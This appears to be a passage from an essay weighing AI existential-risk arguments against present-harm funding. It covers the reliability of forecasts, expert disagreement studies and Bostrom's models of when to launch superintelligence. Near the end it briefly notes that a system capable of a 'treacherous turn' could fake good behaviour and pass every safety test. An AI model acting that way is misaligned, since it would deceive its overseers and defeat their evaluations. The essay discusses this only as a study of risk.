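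The usual reply is that the danger won't last. On this view, humanity is in a "time of perils" because it has invented the means to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control them. A well-behaved superintelligence might help end this period. But to get back to about 10¹⁶ lives, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for that. A defender might say that even a 1% chance of such safety leaves an expected 10¹⁴ lives. This is true, but most of the case then rests on a small chance of an enormous number of lives.

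### Small chances of enormous stakes

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward would be infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs anything they would give up. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that arguments about extinction can go wrong in the same way. If a stranger promised to save 10³⁰ lives in exchange for your wallet, you wouldn't hand it over, although multiplying the number of lives by the chance that the promise is true might favor doing so. There is therefore a problem with multiplying small probabilities by stakes of any size, but philosophers disagree about what it is.

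The simple remedy of ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million can rule out small efforts that add up to a large effect. If each of 20,000 grants lowers the risk of extinction by one in two million, a funder following this rule would reject them all and give up a reduction of one percentage point. Voting is similar, since one vote hardly ever decides an election but millions of them do. It seems reasonable to contribute a small part of something that is fairly likely to work, but not to pay for something whose whole value depends on an absurdly unlikely story. Work on AI safety could fit either description, depending on how large the total risk is and whether anyone can reduce it.

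A more practical worry is that a grant might do harm. Suppose it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps through the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger fear. The expected reduction in risk is then one in 50 million, which amounts to 160 lives if we count only people alive now. A funder who ignored the possible harm would have calculated about 4,100. The programme that saves 1,000 people is now the better choice, and larger stakes don't help a funder who can't tell whether a grant raises or lowers the risk. A project on present harms can also backfire, but people can usually find out that it has.

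### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that nobody has a sound probability to multiply. They say a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to look at similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but we can learn very little from these about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

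A forecaster can also use a reliable model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them work out how often to expect a huge one. No such theory covers technological progress and government, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

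A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either, because very rare events barely affect average scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using Brier scores, that the first is better.

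"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might reveal whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question. The essay doesn't count nuclear war as speculative, because much of the uncertainty about it concerns events that haven't happened yet, and more observation won't remove that uncertainty.

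The asteroid is a good example of why people shouldn't ignore a risk just because it may be zero. A 2% chance was a reason to keep looking. The same reasoning applies to the foundation with two projects. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that *s* is zero and a 10% chance that *s* is 30%. Its average *s* is 3%, so it should choose A, which is worth 12.6. If a study could first reveal the true *s*, the foundation would choose A nine times out of ten, for a value of 12, and B the other time, for a value of 62. The average is then

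0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 62 = 17,

so the study is worth up to 4.4 units, nearly half the cost of a project. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. The difficulty is that astronomers had telescopes, and nobody knows which study would settle what *s* is.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, replies that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making an estimate, but a vaguer one. She notes that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while some published articles were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that numerical forecasts can be useful without a perfect reference class, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works reasonably well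 in geopolitics, so it doesn't answer the objection about extinction.

Another of Hickman's examples helps her case more, though perhaps not as she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

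A foundation that declines to estimate *s* still has to choose, as does a government deciding whether to allow an open release. If the foundation pays for A, it acts as though *s* were below 5.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that A is worthwhile even if the risk is zero, and they recommend policies of that kind. That is a good reason to fund A when money is plentiful, but when A and B compete for the same money, it amounts to a rule that present benefits come first. Someone who thinks *s* is 10% can fairly ask the foundation to justify that rule.

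A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident that restricting AI development would make it worse, and they should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it, because a liberal state shouldn't impose burdens on people for reasons they can reasonably reject.

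That answer is strongest against bans and licences, and applies much less to research grants, which restrict nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor say they object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and that the forecasts may help private decision-makers. In the later essay, they also say governments should pay for more research on risks. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out a charity guessing at *s* and funding B. Another commenter pointed out that a probability of doom doesn't show how much any particular action would change it, which is a problem for charities and governments equally.

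### What people disagree about

Because better evidence is slow to arrive, researchers have tried to find out why people's estimates differ so much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together in April and May 2023. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

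They agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. So part of the dispute is about timing, which matters for the choice between A and B. If the danger is 300 years away, today's methods will almost certainly be obsolete by then, so *s* is close to zero even for someone who is sure the danger will come.

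The gap between 20% and 0.12% also matters less to some decisions than its size suggests. To match the programme that saves 1,000 people, a grant has to lower the risk by one in eight million. That is about a ten-thousandth of the risk as the sceptics estimate it, and less than a millionth of the concerned group's estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% should therefore fund a grant that they think can remove a thousandth of it, while someone at 20% should not if they think the field achieves nothing. How much a grant can achieve deserves at least as much debate as the probability of doom, but it gets far less.

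In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to pick out the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. The researchers also used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

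About 40% of these concerned causes, such as whether defensive AI could make failures recoverable, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts and 11% values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine and points out that nobody could try again after extinction.

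These results fit the Institute's study, but guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of everyone who argues about AI, and speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in these gaps, and two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196. A more important limit is that the study groups people by whether they think extinction is likely, not by whether they would spend money on preventing extinction or on fixing biased software. Two funders can agree on every cause and forecast and still choose differently because only one counts future generations, so values probably matter more to that choice than the 11% figure suggests.

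### Bostrom on the interests of people alive today

Bostrom himself has now worked out what follows if only existing people count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligent medicine they would have 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

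(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

This figure is surprising from someone who did so much to make people fear superintelligence, but it doesn't mean he would accept a 97% risk. It compares launching immediately with never launching, and it depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The simple model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one, but few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death.

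Bostrom's more realistic models ask how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting costs a person with 40 years left about a 2.5% chance of dying first. In the simplest of these models, another year is therefore worthwhile roughly if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

2.5% × (1 − the present chance of catastrophe).

At a 20% chance of catastrophe, waiting a year is worthwhile only if that year's work removes at least two percentage points, or a tenth of the risk. At 5%, the work has to remove nearly half the risk, so waiting is rarely worthwhile. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. It is generally longer for people who value the near future more, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than it is now. People who are old, ill or poor have less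 to lose from a catastrophe and less time to wait.

Counting future generations leads to nearly the opposite recommendation, even with the same facts about AI. If humanity has ten million centuries ahead of it, a delay of one century loses one ten-millionth of that time, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than that. In 2003, Bostrom had made this argument for long delays.

In many of his models, Bostrom finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. If he is right, some of project B's work might take less effort later, but a short pause would achieve little unless people already knew how to do this kind of research.

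He also models safety tests, assuming that a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% chance of causing one would fail four tests out of five. But a system capable of the treacherous turn would pass them all, so the benefit he finds from testing depends on researchers being able to stop a system from faking good behaviour.

In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, has almost no relevance to policy, and will still help people who want to build superintelligence faster. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's moral view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to study one part at a time. The paper also says that it doesn't imply any particular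 policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work into secret military programmes.

Bostrom's assumptions still support safety research, since each percentage point taken off the chance of catastrophe at launch would add 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. A programme that saves 1,000 people, each with 40 years left, adds 40,000 years of life. A project would match that by lowering the risk by about one in 280 million, a much smaller reduction than one in eight million. So a funder who cares only about people alive today has a stronger reason to choose project B if they share Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence than if they expect it to bring only danger.
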